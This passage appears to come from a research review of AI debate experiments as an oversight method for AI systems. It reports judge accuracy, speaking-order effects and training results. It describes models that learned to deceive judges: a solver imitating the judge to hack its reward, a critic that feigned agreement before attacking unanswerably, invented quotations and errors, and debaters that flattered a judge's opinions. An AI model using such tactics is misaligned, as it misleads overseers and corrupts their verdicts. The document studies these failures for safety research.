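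The debate judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started ten points lower, the difference in improvement overstates its final lead, which was about nine points. Another group answered a question related to the one debated and got 58.4% right, too close to chance for the researchers to rule out luck.

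An accuracy of 57.6% is a weak basis for training an AI system, because more than two verdicts in five would be wrong. Pooling several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further.

Model judges were less consistent. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates. The researchers also instructed some model judges to start with a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief but fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Debate strengthened the belief it started with in both cases, which a judge who applied Bayes' rule to the same evidence should not expect to happen on average. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% but was still usually wrong.

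Carro and colleagues then let seven copies of one model discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong answer 27.8% of the time. The right answer therefore had an advantage only when the judges were different models, and even then they were discussing their verdicts, not competing to win a debate.

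### What does the second debater add?

In 2026, researchers reworked the 2018 image experiment to find out why debate helps. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. A computer chose the cells by searching through the possible plays, so poorly trained debaters couldn't explain the results.

One judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then kept fixed, so it took the cells it was shown at face value. When a single adviser chose both an answer and the cells to support it, searching harder made its answers less accurate, by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, because it found unusual combinations of cells that fooled the judge. In a debate, the accuracy of the first debater's answers stayed within about four points of its starting level.

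The other judge kept learning from the cells the players selected, which is closer to strategic updating. On handwritten digits, when this judge could also see the proposed answer, having an opponent no longer helped, with the single adviser reaching 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%.

This fits Milgrom and Roberts' result that competition protects an unsophisticated audience but may be unnecessary for a sophisticated one. Debate could still help more on other tasks. In the complexity proofs, the second debater matters mainly when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and recognising a picture from four cells doesn't require one. The second judge also learned from the correct labels, which a person supervising an advanced AI system wouldn't have.

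### Does speaking last help?

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, speaking last never hurts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested the effect of speaking order with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as debaters and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The debates covered 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. In *sequential* debates, the second debater read the first one's argument before replying in each of three rounds. In *simultaneous* debates, neither debater saw the other's current argument, and the researchers repeated the judging with the order swapped.

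Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference and the debaters were equally good, the second debater would usually win between about 128 and 162 of them. The second debater won significantly more than half in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

This may be the advantage the model describes, or the judge may give too much weight to what it read last. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second debater's text depends on the first's and would make no sense if the order were reversed. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment also can't show whether the second speaker's advantage made verdicts less accurate.

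Training can make the problem worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a concurrent project in which a critic learned to mislead a weaker judge about mathematics. In the longer version of the debates, the critic spoke last, and it learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still improved, apparently because a correct solution remained its best chance of winning, even when it would probably lose.

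Giving the first debater a reply doesn't always help. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal made no difference with their standard judge but helped when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length. A weak judge apparently gains more from hearing both sides again.

### Is it easier to argue for what you believe?

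An AI debater that defends a wrong answer may sincerely believe it. Carro and colleagues therefore asked each model for its view before the debates, and kept only dilemmas on which all four models answered consistently when the question was reworded. All four models won more often when they argued for their own view.

This seems to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers interpret it that way, but the judge's opinions could also explain it. In the simultaneous debates, the judge favoured the same side of a dilemma 84.5% of the time, whichever model defended it. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending them, even if they argued no better.

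The ratings of individual arguments support this doubt. GPT-5-chat compared the arguments each model had made for and against its own view, without being told which were which, and rated those against it as clearer and more relevant. The debaters' apparent difficulty in arguing against their own views may therefore have come from the judge.

When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with the models, the models often chose to defend the judge's opinion instead of their own. A debater who wants only to win would do the same. Debaters who choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, may therefore pick the answer the judge already favors.

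### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Equilibrium results don't show how debaters would reach an equilibrium. The 2023 work on large games describes one way, in which each debater has an oracle for finding best replies. Its limit on a debater's total shortfall implies that the average per debate shrinks over time. With 65 million moves, and ignoring a constant factor, the average falls to 0.01 after about 180,000 debates. If both debaters have an average shortfall of at most ε in a zero-sum game, neither could gain more than 2ε by changing its strategy against the other's average play.

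This guarantee covers the average of all the versions from training, but a developer normally uses the last one. In rock, paper, scissors, two learners can keep switching moves to beat each other while their averages approach the equilibrium. Real training also adjusts a model in small steps and has no oracle that finds the best reply.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times and was not trained. The solver's reward was its share of the eight votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, not for judging or training.

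Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that imitated the judge or the critic. The solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver maintained its peak accuracy.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
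| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two methods, or 45%. The difference at the peak is small, but a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline matters more.

The researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training to see whether the debaters were still changing. Early in training, newer versions beat older ones. After about 40% of training, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but debaters also stop improving if a better reply exists and training can't find it.

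### What did the critic learn?

The solver learned mainly to solve problems, even when the researchers instructed it to give wrong answers. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that one was correct. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and errors.

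This doesn't contradict the 2018 hope that both debaters will be honest, because the rules gave the critic no way to gain by agreeing. The experiment supports the narrower claim that competition can make one debater more accurate while the other remains willing to mislead.

Even this depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials with no word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge preferred long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restrictions, debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge.

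They also checked whether a critic who knows the truth can get the judge to accept it. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. It had the necessary knowledge, so the difficulty was communicating with the judge, who may have been too stubborn or erratic to learn from. The proofs omit this difficulty because they assume that the judge will recognise a valid refutation.

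### Does the opponent need training too?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effects of training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. The group then calculated what would happen if the solver drew ten solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. It would pick the highest-scoring of all 50 with probability 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw.

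On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. Also selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all, not from improving it. A further reply improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

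Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary trials that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because a solver choosing among ten drafts has much less chance to find a fixed critic's weaknesses than one that trains against it for thousands of debates. Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, and its method becomes less precise as the selection of criticisms gets stricter, so it could have missed a small benefit.

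### Failure to learn and an uninformative equilibrium

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, to debate under the prover-estimator protocol. They used the same kind of story questions as the earlier studies. Larger models, rather than people, checked the final sub-claims. Guan and Hou trained debater 2 to make its probability estimates match these checks, and updated debater 1 every fifth round.

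Guan and Hou's measurements show that debater 1 hardly learned. Its behaviour stayed almost the same as before training, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou report more complex failures, in which the debaters exploited weaknesses or settled into uninformative equilibria. Debater 1's sub-claims often had little to do with the original claim. In the sample debate they published, debater 2's estimates stayed close to 0.5.

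Such play isn't an equilibrium of the original game. If debater 2 gives a sub-claim a probability of 0.5 and debater 1 knows whether it is true, debater 1 can gain half a point by saying that the estimate is too low or too high, and a capable debater would have done so. The theory assumes debaters who can split a question sensibly and find good replies, and these small models, with brief training and shallow debates, could do neither. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train, but it doesn't show that the protocol's incentives are wrong.

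In the reworked image experiment, the rules did lead debaters to play uninformatively. In one version, each debater named an answer before revealing any cells, and the score was the difference between the judge's confidence in the two answers. The second debater often named the same answer as the first. The difference was then zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative cells. In two-turn debates about handwritten digits, the first debater's answer was right 93.8% of the time, but a judge who saw only the revealed cells was right 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than a judge shown random cells.

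Letting the second debater wait until the end to name an answer again gave both debaters a reason to reveal useful cells. The judge's accuracy rose to 87.8%, but the accuracy of the first debater's own answers fell to 88.1%.
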